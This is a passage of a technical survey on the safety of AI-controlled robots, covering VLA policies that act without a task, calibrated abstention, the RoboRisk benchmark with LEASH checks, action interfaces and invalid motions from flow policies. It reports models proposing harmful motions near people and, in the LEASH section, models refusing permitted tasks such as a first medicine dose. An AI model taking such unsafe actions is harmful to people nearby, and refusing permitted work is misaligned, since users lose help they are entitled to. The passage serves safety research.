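A missing exit cannot be the whole explanation, because RoboHarm ran on the same software and Fable still refused 20 times. Training probably contributes too. Anthropic reports that nearly all of Claude 4's training environments for harmlessness were conversations in which the model had no tools to call. A model trained that way gets little practice at refusing when its output is an action. But the report concerns an older model family and doesn't show how much such training would change a robot's behaviour.

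### Policies that never hold still

VLAs provide a clearer test of the training explanation because their demonstrations contain few examples of stopping. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers even delete the moments when the arm is still. The paper cites a separate test in which the VLA π₀.₅ completed harmful requests no matter how explicitly they stated the reason.

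Their own experiment tested missing and meaningless instructions. They ran six trained policies in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible, from 200 starting arrangements of the objects. For each arrangement, they varied the instruction while keeping the scene and random seeds the same. Some instructions named a task, while others were empty, vague ("do something") or nonsense ("xxx"). Two of the policies also received instructions that described impossible actions. They counted a robot as holding still if it touched nothing, completed nothing and moved its arm less than five centimetres.

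The experiment distinguishes two failures, starting to move when there is no task and completing a task that nobody requested. All six policies started moving in all 200 runs with an empty instruction. Five of them completed a task in between 30.5% and 94.0% of those runs. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of them, but almost always moved to the stove and touched it.

One possible reason is that the scene alone often determines the right motion in training. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without any instructions and found that it still succeeded in 44.6% of test runs, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with them. The instruction does affect which task the robot does in a kitchen where all ten tasks are possible. Jang and colleagues tested two policies in this setting, and they completed the named task in 92% and 96% of runs. But when the instruction was impossible,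 such as eating the cheese, the policies completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs rather than doing nothing.

Jang and colleagues compared three ways to keep robot policies from starting to move without a task. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six policies. It also cut SmolVLA's success rate on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The second method compares the action chunk the policy generates for the given instruction with the one it generates for an empty instruction. If the two differ by no more than the policy's ordinary random variation, the robot holds still. This worked for five policies, which held still in at least 96% of runs without a task. But for π₀.₅, the method let through 34% of the nonsense inputs and blocked 22% of the genuine instructions.

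The third method supplied the missing training examples. For about 15% of the training samples, the researchers replaced the instruction with an empty, vague or random one and the action with a command to stay still. The resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 runs with empty, vague or nonsense inputs, and their success on real instructions hardly changed. So a VLA doesn't need a special symbol for declining, because it can be trained to output a chunk of zero motion instead. But with two of the three policies, the arm often drifted more than five centimetres. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three policies started acting every time and completed some task in 66–70% of runs. They had learned to recognise a non-task by its wording, and a request for a missing object is worded like a real task.

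None of the kitchen tasks was hazardous, so these figures measure unrequested action, not harm. But a policy that can't stay still when there is nothing to do has no obvious way to refuse a task it shouldn't do.

### Calibrated abstention

A separate check can make the decision to hold still. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, had proposed one in May 2026, five months before that experiment. The name stands for "best of K bad options". Some robot systems generate K candidate chunks and carry out the one that a scorer ranks highest, even if all K are unsafe. BOKBO adds the option of carrying out none of them:

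1. The software makes K variants of the policy's chunk by adding random noise of size σ, and a scorer picks the best, a\*.
2. A small network estimates the risk s that a\* will cause a safety violation, from the camera images, the robot's joint state, the chunk and the identity of the task. It has learned this from earlier runs with known outcomes.
3. The algorithm then takes a separate calibration set of n past decisions and finds the highest cut-off τ for which

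   (number of decisions with s ≤ τ that proved unsafe) / n ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1)

   where ε is the violation rate that the designer will accept.
4. The robot carries out a\* if s ≤ τ and abstains otherwise.

With ε = 0.05 and n = 75, the right-hand side is about 0.037, so the cut-off may let through at most two unsafe decisions. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the next decision being unsafe.

Singh and colleagues say their guarantee limits the share of executed decisions that are unsafe. Their calibration step supports a slightly weaker guarantee, because it divides the number of unsafe executions by all decisions, including those on which the robot abstains. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions and 5% of all decisions are unsafe executions, then 6.4% of executed decisions are unsafe. The guarantee also requires future decisions to come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

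In simulation with OpenVLA-OFT, 8.6% of decisions caused a violation when the robot never abstained. With BOKBO, the median violation rate was 2.7%, the robot acted 78% of the time, and task success rose from 68% to 70%. The violation rate among executed decisions stayed below the 5% target in 86% of random splits of the data. In a larger test, a cut-off chosen without the correction had an average violation rate of 3.4%, close to BOKBO's 3.1%, but its rate reached 14.3% at worst, compared with 6.1% for BOKBO. When the noise exceeded the calibrated range, the violation rate rose back to 8.7%.

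Singh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among the K candidates could replace the trained risk network. Disagreement correlated at 0.98 with the amount of added noise, but hardly at all with violations.

BOKBO gives a VLA a way to decline to act, but almost all the violations it learned to predict were excessive contact forces. The force limit for each task comes from expert demonstrations. A robot that completes the wrong task or carries a knife to a toddler would stay within this limit if it moved gently. Extending the method to such cases would require labelled examples of them. The designers would also have to decide what the robot does after abstaining, since holding still isn't always safe.

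### Harmless words, hazardous scenes

Much of the earlier testing used instructions that were harmful as worded. For instance, Lindahl (2025) describes an audit in which language models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten earlier benchmarks and studies. Seven tested tasks that were harmful as a whole, and none tested whether a robot remembers a hazard from an earlier instruction.

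The RoboRisk benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In some, the robot should refuse the whole task. In others, the task is fine but the obvious way of doing it is unsafe, such as carrying a drink straight over a laptop to a coaster. Others introduce a sudden hazard, such as a hand reaching into the basket where the robot is about to put a knife. Some require the robot to remember something the user mentioned earlier, such as an allergy. Another group has text planted in the scene, and harm was rare in these tasks. A human reviewer judged every run, and "harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a blade over somebody's hand.

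Zhu and colleagues tested general models that control the robot directly, with and without a set of safety checks called LEASH. These are the harm rates in simulation:

| Model | Refuse the task | Find a safer way | Sudden hazard | Memory | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5% → 0% | 31.7% → 0% | 2.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 11.2% → 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.9% → 0% | 52.4% → 6.3% | 8.9% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 18.5% → 1.4% |
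| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% → 1.1% | 22.2% → 9.5% | 17.8% → 20.0% | 2.2% → 0% | 9.1% → 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82.8% → 20.7% | 71.4% → 14.3% | 77.8% → 17.8% | 37.8% → 0% | 61.2% → 12.7% |

Without LEASH, the three stronger models caused harm most often when the robot had to find a safer way to do the task. This supports the explanation that the hazard lies in the scene, and that the wording of the request contains nothing to trigger a refusal in a model trained to refuse harmful requests. That explanation can't account for Grover's results, where the wording did reveal the danger. The zeros for the memory tasks also need careful interpretation, because a third of those tasks involve a limit on medicine, and both Astra and Sol declined even the first, permitted dose in all 15 runs.

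LEASH adds checks at three points. Before planning starts, a fast decision model scores the instruction and the camera images, and a low score ends the task. The same model scores each proposed action before the robot executes it. During a long motion, the software also pauses before the gripper opens or the arm pours so that the model can score the step again, because either may have become unsafe since the motion began. A low score at either later check blocks the step, and the planning model has to propose another. The planning model and all three checks receive the same 13 written safety rules.

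The large fall in harm did not always mean that the robot found a safer way to do the task. On tasks that required a safer way, Astra's harm rate fell by 32 points, but safe completions rose by only three points, from 57.1% to 60.3%. Most of the remaining runs ended unfinished. Astra's overall safe success rate rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%, but only because RoboRisk counts refusing a wholly harmful task as a success. On the other tasks, the rate fell from 74.6% to 72.0%.

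It is also hard to tell how much the checks themselves contributed, because the models without LEASH did not receive the written rules, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules alone. The check on the instruction caught only about half of the harmful tasks, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves. More than 99.9% of the actions that the later checks approved for these two models were safe, but this is weak evidence that the checks can catch danger, because the models rarely proposed anything harmful once they had the rules. When the weaker GPT-6 Luna did the planning, at least 25 unsafe actions got through.

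LEASH suits slow planning models better than it suits VLAs. Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, which is minor in a four-minute run but several times the half-second a VLA may spend on one part of a chunk.

On the real arm, four of the five models caused no harm with LEASH, but each had only 13 runs, and a true harm rate of 20% could still produce that result. These four models also refused too readily, the opposite of the fault seen in RoboHarm. Without LEASH, they declined to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to hand someone a knife, and did not move the arm at all. With LEASH, some lifted the arm, but none completed either task. In simulation, Astra and Sol had rarely declined such tasks. The "person" was a mannequin, and when a phone or a power strip replaced its arm, the same models started at once. In about half of the refusals to stab the doll in RoboHarm, the models said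 it might be a real infant. In both experiments, refusals seem to have depended more on whether a person appeared to be present than on the consequences of the action.

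## What each kind of action output allows

A model can propose only the actions its interface can express, whether or not it notices a danger. A policy that outputs motor commands can express almost any motion the arm can make, while one that picks from six named skills can express only those six. The interface also determines where a safety check can go, because software can block an action in advance only if the action is in a form it can evaluate.

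### Discrete tokens

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a token from a fixed vocabulary, and early VLAs generated motion the same way. The standard example is *OpenVLA* (2024), which emits seven tokens for each command. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) explains that these represent changes in the gripper's position and rotation, and whether the gripper is open or shut. For each of the seven quantities, OpenVLA's developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. They overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary so that each one stood for a bin. At run time, software converts the bin numbers back into distances and angles for the arm to follow, about six times a second.

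Seven choices among 256 bins give 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible commands. The vocabulary marks none of them as forbidden, and nobody could mark them in advance, because the tokens describe movement relative to the gripper's current position. If the sideways range is two centimetres in either direction, bin 200 means a move of about 1.1 cm to the right. That move is harmless over the sink but breaks a wine glass one centimetre to the gripper's right.

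OpenVLA's binning limits the size of each step, because its developers set the range of the bins to exclude the most extreme actions in the training data. With a limit of 2 cm per step and six commands a second, the gripper could move sideways at no more than 12 cm per second. RT-2's bins covered the full range of recorded actions, so a single violent jerk in the data could have allowed it to command larger steps. A speed limit makes a collision gentler but doesn't prevent one, since ten permitted steps in a row still cover 20 cm.

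The natural time to check an action token is before the software draws it. The model first assigns a probability to every token, so the software can set the probability of unwanted tokens to zero, which is known as token masking. This is simplest when each token has a fixed physical meaning, as in OpenVLA. Some newer schemes give up fixed meanings for efficiency. MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA, encodes ten steps of motion in seven tokens, which a learned decoder turns back into a path. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes FAST+, which rewrites the actions as a sum of cosine waves and then merges common combinations into single tokens. In these schemes, a single token can affect much of the motion, and the software may have to decode the whole string to determine where the arm would go.

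### Continuous commands

The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (October 2025) still called binning the most common way to represent actions, but many leading models now output numbers directly. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes its output as "Robot actions as numerical values". Physical Intelligence's models use a separate network, the action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it into a list of motor values. Such generators can also produce invalid motions.

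The Physical Intelligence models also show why a check has to attach to the output that drives the robot. *π\*₀.₆* explains that its model is trained to predict both FAST tokens and continuous actions, but the action expert never receives the tokens as input, and the model predicts the two independently. Masking a token would therefore not change the motion.

Continuous outputs usually have built-in bounds. For example, *PrT-Flow* (2026) passes each raw output u through the function a = tanh u, which maps it to between −1 and 1, and the robot's software can then scale the result to physical units. This prevents a faulty output from producing an extremely large joint angle. But it limits each number separately, so one command can be at one end of the range and the next, a fiftieth of a second later, at the other.

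The numbers are usually targets, and a simpler controller turns them into force. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) gives the usual formula, for a humanoid with 29 joints:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here τ is the motor torque, q is the measured joint angle, q̇ is the joint's speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed constants. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. The policy sets a new target 50 times a second, and the controller recalculates the torque 200 times a second.

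A position command is also a force command when something blocks the joint. Suppose the controller's stiffness, K_p, is 100 newton-metres per radian and somebody's hand stops the joint 0.1 radians short of its target. The motor then applies 10 newton-metres, which presses on the hand with about 25 newtons if the contact is 40 cm from the joint. If the next target is 0.2 radians further on and the hand still blocks the joint, the force triples. A check that only compares positions with a permitted range won't detect the extra force. Designers can cap the torque instead, or add a safety layer that replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one.

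### Joint angles or gripper positions

Continuous commands can describe either the gripper or the joints. *π₀.₇* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a steerable general-purpose VLA from Physical Intelligence that can output either kind. A label in the model's prompt, "joint" or "ee" (end-effector, meaning the gripper), selects which one. When the model outputs gripper positions, a numerical solver finds joint angles that would put the gripper there.

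Some rules are easy to write when a policy outputs gripper positions. To keep the gripper out of a ten-centimetre zone around the wine glass, software only has to compare the gripper's position with the glass's. If the command is relative, the software must first add it to the gripper's current position. Relative commands are common because they transfer well between robots. *GR00T H N1.7*, a medical model related to NVIDIA's humanoid models, uses them for seven robot platforms, including surgical ones.

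However, an arm can still swing its elbow into a person while its gripper follows a safe path. A gripper's position and orientation take six numbers to specify, and many arms have seven joints, which leaves one degree of freedom over. Suppose the upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long and the wrist is 40 cm from the shoulder. The elbow can then lie anywhere on a circle of radius √(30² − 20²), or about 22 cm, around the line from shoulder to wrist, so it could end up 45 cm from where it started without the gripper moving. A six-joint arm has less freedom, but the solver may still have to choose between holding the elbow high and holding it low. Checking only the gripper's path can't rule out an elbow collision, so the check has to run again on the joint angles the solver chooses.

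Joint commands leave no such choice to the solver, because they specify the whole arm. But range limits on each joint don't rule out collisions, because a collision depends on several joints at once. For example, suppose an arm that moves in a horizontal plane has two 30 cm segments, and a glass stands 30 cm ahead of the shoulder and 30 cm to its left. If the shoulder points straight ahead and the elbow bends 90 degrees to the left, the gripper hits the glass. If the elbow stays straight instead, the arm misses the glass by 30 cm. It also misses if the shoulder turns 90 degrees to the left while the elbow stays bent. Range limits could prevent the collision only by forbidding the straight-ahead shoulder angle or the 90-degree elbow bend, and either would also rule out one of the two safe positions. A proper check computes where every segment of the arm will be and compares that with a map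 of the scene, so errors in the map can make the check wrong.

The choice of action output matters more for humanoids because they can also walk into things. *CLIFT* (2026) runs Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1 humanoid, where the model outputs joint angles for the arms and hands, and walking speeds and a heading for the legs. A designer can make that robot walk slowly by capping the speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that outputs joint targets for the whole body, including the legs, 200 times a second. That output doesn't include a walking speed to cap, so a designer has to limit the robot's speed another way.

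In Helix 02, a second neural network called System 0 follows the joint targets and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure says it keeps every motion smooth, safe and stable. System 0 receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base but no camera images, so it may keep the robot from falling but cannot detect a wine glass in the robot's path. Checking the joint targets also doesn't fully check the robot's motion, since System 0 may depart from a target to keep the robot balanced.

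### Action chunks

Policies usually output both kinds of continuous command in chunks, and the robot acts on old information while it carries out each chunk. An arm moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 15 cm if it carries out half a second of actions before using a new camera image. If somebody reaches for the mug at one metre per second just after the camera takes its picture, their hand travels 50 cm in the same half second.

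The interval varies a lot between systems. *RoboQuest* (2026), which trains robots to search and inspect, uses chunks of one second. *CLIFT* uses chunks of 1.6 seconds and replans only when each chunk is finished. These are the distances at 0.3 metres per second, assuming no computing delay:

| System | Carried out per observation | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenVLA* | 1 command | 0.17 s | 5 cm |
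| Ai and colleagues, most robots | 15 or 25 commands of 50 | 0.3 or 0.5 s | 9 or 15 cm |
| *RoboQuest*, in simulation | all 20 commands | 1.0 s | 30 cm |
| *CLIFT*, humanoid | the whole chunk | 1.6 s | 48 cm |

Computing delay makes the information older still. Ai and colleagues trained π₀.₇ to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds. At that delay, with 25 commands per observation, the last command before a new chunk takes over is based on an image about 0.74 seconds old, and the arm has moved 22 cm since then. One of their robots, a pair of heavier UR5e arms, runs at 20 commands a second instead of 50. If it also carries out 25 commands per observation, they take 1.25 seconds, before adding any delay. Running a model remotely would add network time, which matters now that Physical Intelligence offers its latest models as a cloud service.

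The distance an arm covers on each observation depends as much on its speed as on how long it acts on that observation, so doubling the speed doubles the distance. The prompt for π₀.₇ includes a label for how long the task should take. Ai and colleagues set it to the 15th percentile of the training runs, which asks for a faster run than most in the data.

A chunk can express anything that its individual commands can, plus harm that builds up across them. Even with a limit of two centimetres per step, 25 steps can move the gripper half a metre. But a chunk also lets software test the whole path before the arm starts, and shorten or reject it. When OpenVLA outputs a single command that moves the gripper one centimetre towards the glass, the software can't check whether the next command will turn it aside. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a policy that predicts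 50 commands but carries out at most 32, so that it can revise the rest after the next observation. Cutting that number further when a person is near would shorten the time the robot moves without a new observation, but would require more computation.

*Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) describes some newer systems, called world-action models, that predict video frames along with the action chunk. Software could also check the predicted video for problems, such as a toppled glass, before the arm moves, but a model that gets the motion wrong may well get the video wrong too.

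### Named skills and function calls

With a skill interface, the model outputs the name of a ready-made behaviour and its arguments, such as place(mug, rack), and other software controls the motors. Li and colleagues cite SayCan, an early system that used a language model as a robot's high-level planner. General-purpose models now do the same through function calling, which chatbots also use to run web searches.

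Google DeepMind's reasoning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, outputs only text, according to its model card (2026). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers declare VLAs or navigation software as tools, which the model then calls. In their demonstration, the model fetches a snack by calling the movement functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog.

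Calls are far easier to inspect than motor values. A library of six skills, ten objects and ten places allows at most 600 calls, so a person could read them all and forbid place(glass, hot_plate). Rules about order are just as simple to write, such as requiring switch_off(hot_plate) to succeed before lift(mug). The library can also include a function for declining the task, which many robot interfaces lack. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls.

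Choosing from a skill library makes a robot less flexible. When its hands are full, Helix 02 closes a drawer with its hip and lifts a dishwasher door with its foot. A robot limited to a library of hand skills cannot do either until someone adds those actions. A missing skill can also deprive the robot of a way to avoid an accident, such as sliding the wine glass aside before moving the mug.

A permitted skill can still be unsafe in the wrong state. Pouring from a kettle into a mug is safe until somebody puts a hand over the mug, but the skill call is the same in both cases. A precondition such as "no hand near the mug" prevents this only if the software can detect the hand.

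A rule that the plate must be off before the mug moves depends on the model correctly judging that the plate is off, and current models are uneven at this. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. But when sorting video frames into five levels of task progress, it was right 57.4% of the time. In a test of finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds.

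Real robots have already had accidents of this kind. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 steered a robot dog around an office. The model identified a small bin ahead but judged from a marker on the camera image that the bin was out of the way. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, steered towards a glass door because it reflected the target. A list of forbidden commands would not include walking forward, which is ordinarily harmless.

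A check on the call also doesn't cover how the skill moves the arm. If place(mug, rack) starts a conventional motion planner, the planner can search for a path that avoids every object on its map. If it starts a VLA, the VLA generates the path from camera images, and the arm may hit the glass even though the call was correct. Kim and colleagues note more generally that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe action proposals. Google DeepMind accordingly recommends several layers for its On-Device model: a reasoning model for the meaning of the task, low-level controllers for collision-free motion, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. Its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 also prohibits safety-critical uses, including any where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. On a strict reading, this might include use in a kitchen with a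 hot plate.

A language model can also review the motor values themselves. Berman and colleagues tested this in simulation with a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each seven-number command, and a language model that could accept, adjust or replace it. On 40 standard tasks, every language model did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest in the study overall, often overrode commands that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, several models did somewhat better. The study measured success, not harm, so it doesn't show how well such a reviewer would catch dangerous commands. Speed is also an obstacle, as with the LEASH checks. At the response rates Berman and colleagues give for current language models, even a review without extended reasoning takes 2.5 to 5 seconds.

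### Generated code

A model can write a program that calls skills, with loops, conditions and arithmetic, instead of calling them one at a time. Li and colleagues mention Code as Policies as an early example. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* supports both function calling and code execution, according to its developer documentation.

Code restores some of the lost flexibility. In the study by Berman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote strong programs for balancing a simulated robot dog, but did far worse when they had to set the motor values themselves at each step. A program can also react faster than the model that wrote it. Controlling the dog in real time takes about 83 commands a second, which a short program can easily produce but a model that answers once every few seconds cannot.

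The unsafe actions a program can express depend on the functions it can call. A program that can call only grasp and place can do only what a sequence of skill calls could do, though a loop lets it repeat those actions many times. Some of the programs in that study could set joint torques, which lets a program express any motion the robot can make.

Code's main advantage is that people and software can inspect it before it runs. A reader can check that the program switches the plate off, if it is on, before lifting the mug. Software can scan the code for forbidden functions and run it in a simulator first. But many values exist only at run time. If the program moves the robot to five centimetres right of wherever the camera finds the mug, a reader can't tell whether the wine glass will be there. Simulation helps only if the simulated counter has a glass in the same place.

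Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that, even in principle, no checker can decide for every possible program whether it will ever make a forbidden call. In practice, designers can restrict the language, for example by banning unbounded loops, or inspect each call as the program makes it. Inspecting each call has the same strengths and blind spots as checking skill calls, and it works only if the program can't bypass the approved functions. Berman and colleagues note that a general-purpose chat model can already, on a good run, write and download its own tools to walk a robot dog slowly through a maze.

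### Matching checks to interfaces

A single robot often combines these interfaces. A reasoning model may call a skill that runs a VLA, which outputs a chunk of joint angles. Each of those outputs can have its own check.

| Action interface | Restrictions it admits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokens | Removing tokens before the choice; capping the size of each step | Permitted steps that add up to a collision; motion hidden in compressed tokens |
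| Gripper positions | Keep-out zones and speed limits for the gripper | An elbow or forearm that hits someone |
| Joint angles | Limits on range, speed and torque; a collision test for every segment of the arm | Collisions with anything missing from the map |
| Action chunks | Testing the whole path in advance; carrying out fewer commands per observation | Anything that moves after the camera image |
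| Skills and function calls | Rules on names, arguments, order and preconditions | A wrong belief about the scene; an unsafe path inside the skill |
| Generated code | Limits on available functions; simulation; inspecting each call as it runs | Unsafe values computed at run time; unapproved tools |

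## Why continuous action generators produce invalid motions

A policy that outputs continuous motor values can generate a path through a wine glass even after training only on demonstrations that avoid the glass. This happens partly because of how these policies turn random noise into motion, not just because their outputs can represent such a path.

### From noise to motion

Two valid motions can average to an invalid one. If half the demonstrators pass ten centimetres to the left of the glass and half pass ten centimetres to the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error goes straight into the glass. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on a surgical robot trained on two ways of grasping tissue. A policy trained by plain regression averaged the two and never succeeded.

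Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid averaging by taking random noise as an extra input, so that different draws can lead to different motions, or modes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the usual training recipe for flow matching:

1. Take a demonstrated chunk a and a list z of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a bell curve.
2. Pick a random t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: xₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·z.
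3. Train a network v to output the difference a − z when it receives xₜ, t and the observation o, by minimising squared error.

At run time there is no demonstrated chunk. The software draws z, sets x = z, and repeats a small update K times, with t rising from 0 towards 1:

x ← x + (1/K) · v(x, t, o)

Pan and colleagues used nine updates. At first x is nearly all noise, and the network's output points towards an average of left and right. Once x drifts slightly left, the left-hand demonstrations fit it better, so the next update pushes it further left.

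Diffusion policies work similarly. The network estimates the noise in a noisy chunk, and the software uses that estimate to compute a clean chunk, then adds back a smaller amount of noise before the next round. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes a common version that adds back the estimated noise instead of drawing new noise. In that version, as in flow matching, the initial draw of noise is the only random step. *FlowDAgger* (2026) notes that, for a fixed observation, the noise alone determines the action.

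To see how starting noise relates to the route taken, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, ran an ordinary flow policy 1,000 times on a simulated navigation task with four routes to the goal. The average starting noise rose steadily from the lowest route to the highest, although the noise regions for neighbouring routes overlapped a lot. When they centred the noise on the average for the lowest route, the policy took that route in 62% of runs.

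### The motion between left and right

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, analyse what happens at the border between such regions. They call a physically invalid action an action hallucination, and define its probability in state s as

H(s) = Pr[ f(s, π(s, Z)) = 0 ]

Here Z is the random noise and π(s, Z) is the action the policy makes from it. The function f is 1 if the robot could carry out the action without breaking physical or environmental limits at any point, and 0 otherwise. Hitting an obstacle or exceeding a joint limit counts as invalid.

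Suppose a shelf stops the arm from going over the glass, so every valid chunk must pass it on the left or right. Some noise z₁ produces a path to the left, and some z₂ produces a path to the right. If the map from noise to motion is continuous, gradually changing the noise from z₁ to z₂ also shifts the path gradually, so somewhere in between the path must go into the glass. Noise very close to that value also gives a path into the glass, because the path barely moves. The bad noise values therefore fill a region with nonzero volume, which Soh and Lim call a seam. A bell curve gives every such region a positive probability, so H is greater than zero.

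More data or longer training can narrow the seam, but can't remove it while the policy still covers both sides and the map stays continuous.

### How wide the seam must be

The width depends on two quantities. W is half the gap between the safe modes in action space, and L is the most that the action can change per unit change in the noise. A small L means a smooth map. With M safe modes, Soh and Lim prove that

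H ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ( Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L ) − pᵢ ] − q

where the sum runs over the modes, pᵢ is the probability of drawing noise that leads to mode i, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. L only has to hold for noise up to a chosen size. The tail term q is the probability of drawing larger noise, which pᵢ also excludes.

The proof puts a border of thickness W/L around each mode's region of noise. Left and right actions are at least 2W apart, so the noise regions that produce them are at least 2W/L apart. Noise in the border around one region produces an action that is outside that mode but too close to it to be in the other, so the action is invalid. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives the minimum probability that noise falls in a border this thick.

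With two equally likely modes, each has probability (1 − H)/2. Substituting this and ignoring q gives

H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1

If the nearest safe paths on either side of the glass are 12 cm apart, W is 6 cm. The table gives the minimum rate of invalid motions for different degrees of smoothness, and the chance of at least one in 20 independent choices of this kind:

| W/L | Most the path can shift per unit of noise | Invalid, per sample | At least one in 20 |
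|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 m | 8% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 1.2 m | 4% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 6 m | 0.8% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 60 m | 0.08% | 1.6% |

These illustrative values of W/L, which were not measured on a robot, show how steep the map must be near the border before invalid motions become rare. Developers usually prefer smooth maps because smoothness makes training more stable, so a change that helps training may widen the seam.

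Soh and Lim confirmed the geometric relationship on a toy problem built to satisfy the theorem, in which an action is a point in a plane and the safe actions form separate strips. They trained flow and diffusion models only on safe points and drew a million samples from each. The share of invalid samples rose with W/L and roughly in line with the number of strips.

The policy can also avoid the seam by dropping a mode. *MARS Policy* (2026) reports that flow matching tends to drift towards a single mode. Always passing on the left avoids the glass, but leaves the robot without an alternative when somebody's hand is on that side.

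Covering both modes causes another problem when the robot replans. Each chunk normally starts from fresh noise, so consecutive chunks can follow incompatible modes (*SEAM*, 2026). An arm that starts to the left and then switches to the right may end up in front of the glass even if each chunk was valid when generated.

### Precision in contact tasks

Generators can also fail when the only safe mode is thin. Soh and Lim give the example of grasping a mug from the side. They describe the grasp with seven numbers for the gripper's position and orientation, but a valid grasp has only two free choices, the angle around the mug and the height. The other five numbers must be right to within a tolerance δ, so the volume of valid actions shrinks as δ⁵. Halving the tolerance reduces that volume to 1/32.

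To keep hitting this target, the policy has to pack its probability into the smaller volume. In general, with d numbers per action and k free choices, keeping the invalid rate below η requires

N · σ⁻ᵈ ≥ C · (1 − η) · δ^−(d−k)

N is the largest number of separate noise values that give the same action, σ is the smallest factor by which the map locally scales distances near the valid set, and C is a constant. As δ shrinks, the policy produces invalid grasps unless it folds, mapping many noise values to the same action (large N), or collapses, squeezing a large volume of noise into a small volume of actions (small σ). An ideal flow is reversible, so it cannot fold and can avoid invalid grasps only by collapsing.

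Repeated refinement makes the collapse easier to learn. To shrink a spread of one metre to one millimetre, a single update must compress it by a factor of 1,000, but ten updates can do it by each halving the spread. The minimum number of updates grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the mug experiment, which used synthetic grasps and no robot, tighter tolerances sharply raised the invalid rate, and each update compressed the spread less when there were more updates.

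Soh and Lim cite as support Pan and colleagues, who compared flow policies with regression policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks and found a clear advantage for flow on only a few tasks, which needed high precision. They traced the advantage to repeated computation combined with noise during training. But they also matched flow's performance with a policy that makes only two passes through the network and uses no noise at run time. Such a policy has no random spread to compress, so this form of the barrier doesn't apply to it. More updates don't always help. In *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 69% success with both one and ten flow updates. *Dense-Jump Flow Matching with Non-Uniform Time Scheduling for Robotic Policies* (2025) aims to reduce the harm that extra updates can do.

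### Generating and checking many candidates

Small error rates compound over a long task. If each choice a policy makes has at most a 96% chance of being valid and keeping the goal within reach, 20 choices in a row have at most a 44% chance of success, and 200 have at most a 0.03% chance. Soh and Lim call this the horizon barrier.

An obvious response is to generate whole plans, test each one in a simulator or with a learned checker, and carry out the first that passes. Soh and Lim bound the two ways this can fail. If the planner tries up to q candidates, a share ρ of candidates is valid, and the checker accepts a share c of valid plans and a share ε of invalid ones, then

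Pr(invalid plan accepted) ≤ qε  and  Pr(nothing accepted) ≤ (1 − cρ)^q

Extra candidates lower the second bound but raise the first. Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan and one in 1,000 invalid ones. For the 20-choice task, eight candidates include a valid plan more than 99% of the time, and about 0.1% of accepted plans are invalid. The 200-choice task needs about 16,000 candidates for the same chance of including a valid plan, and about 78% of accepted plans are invalid because valid plans are so rare.

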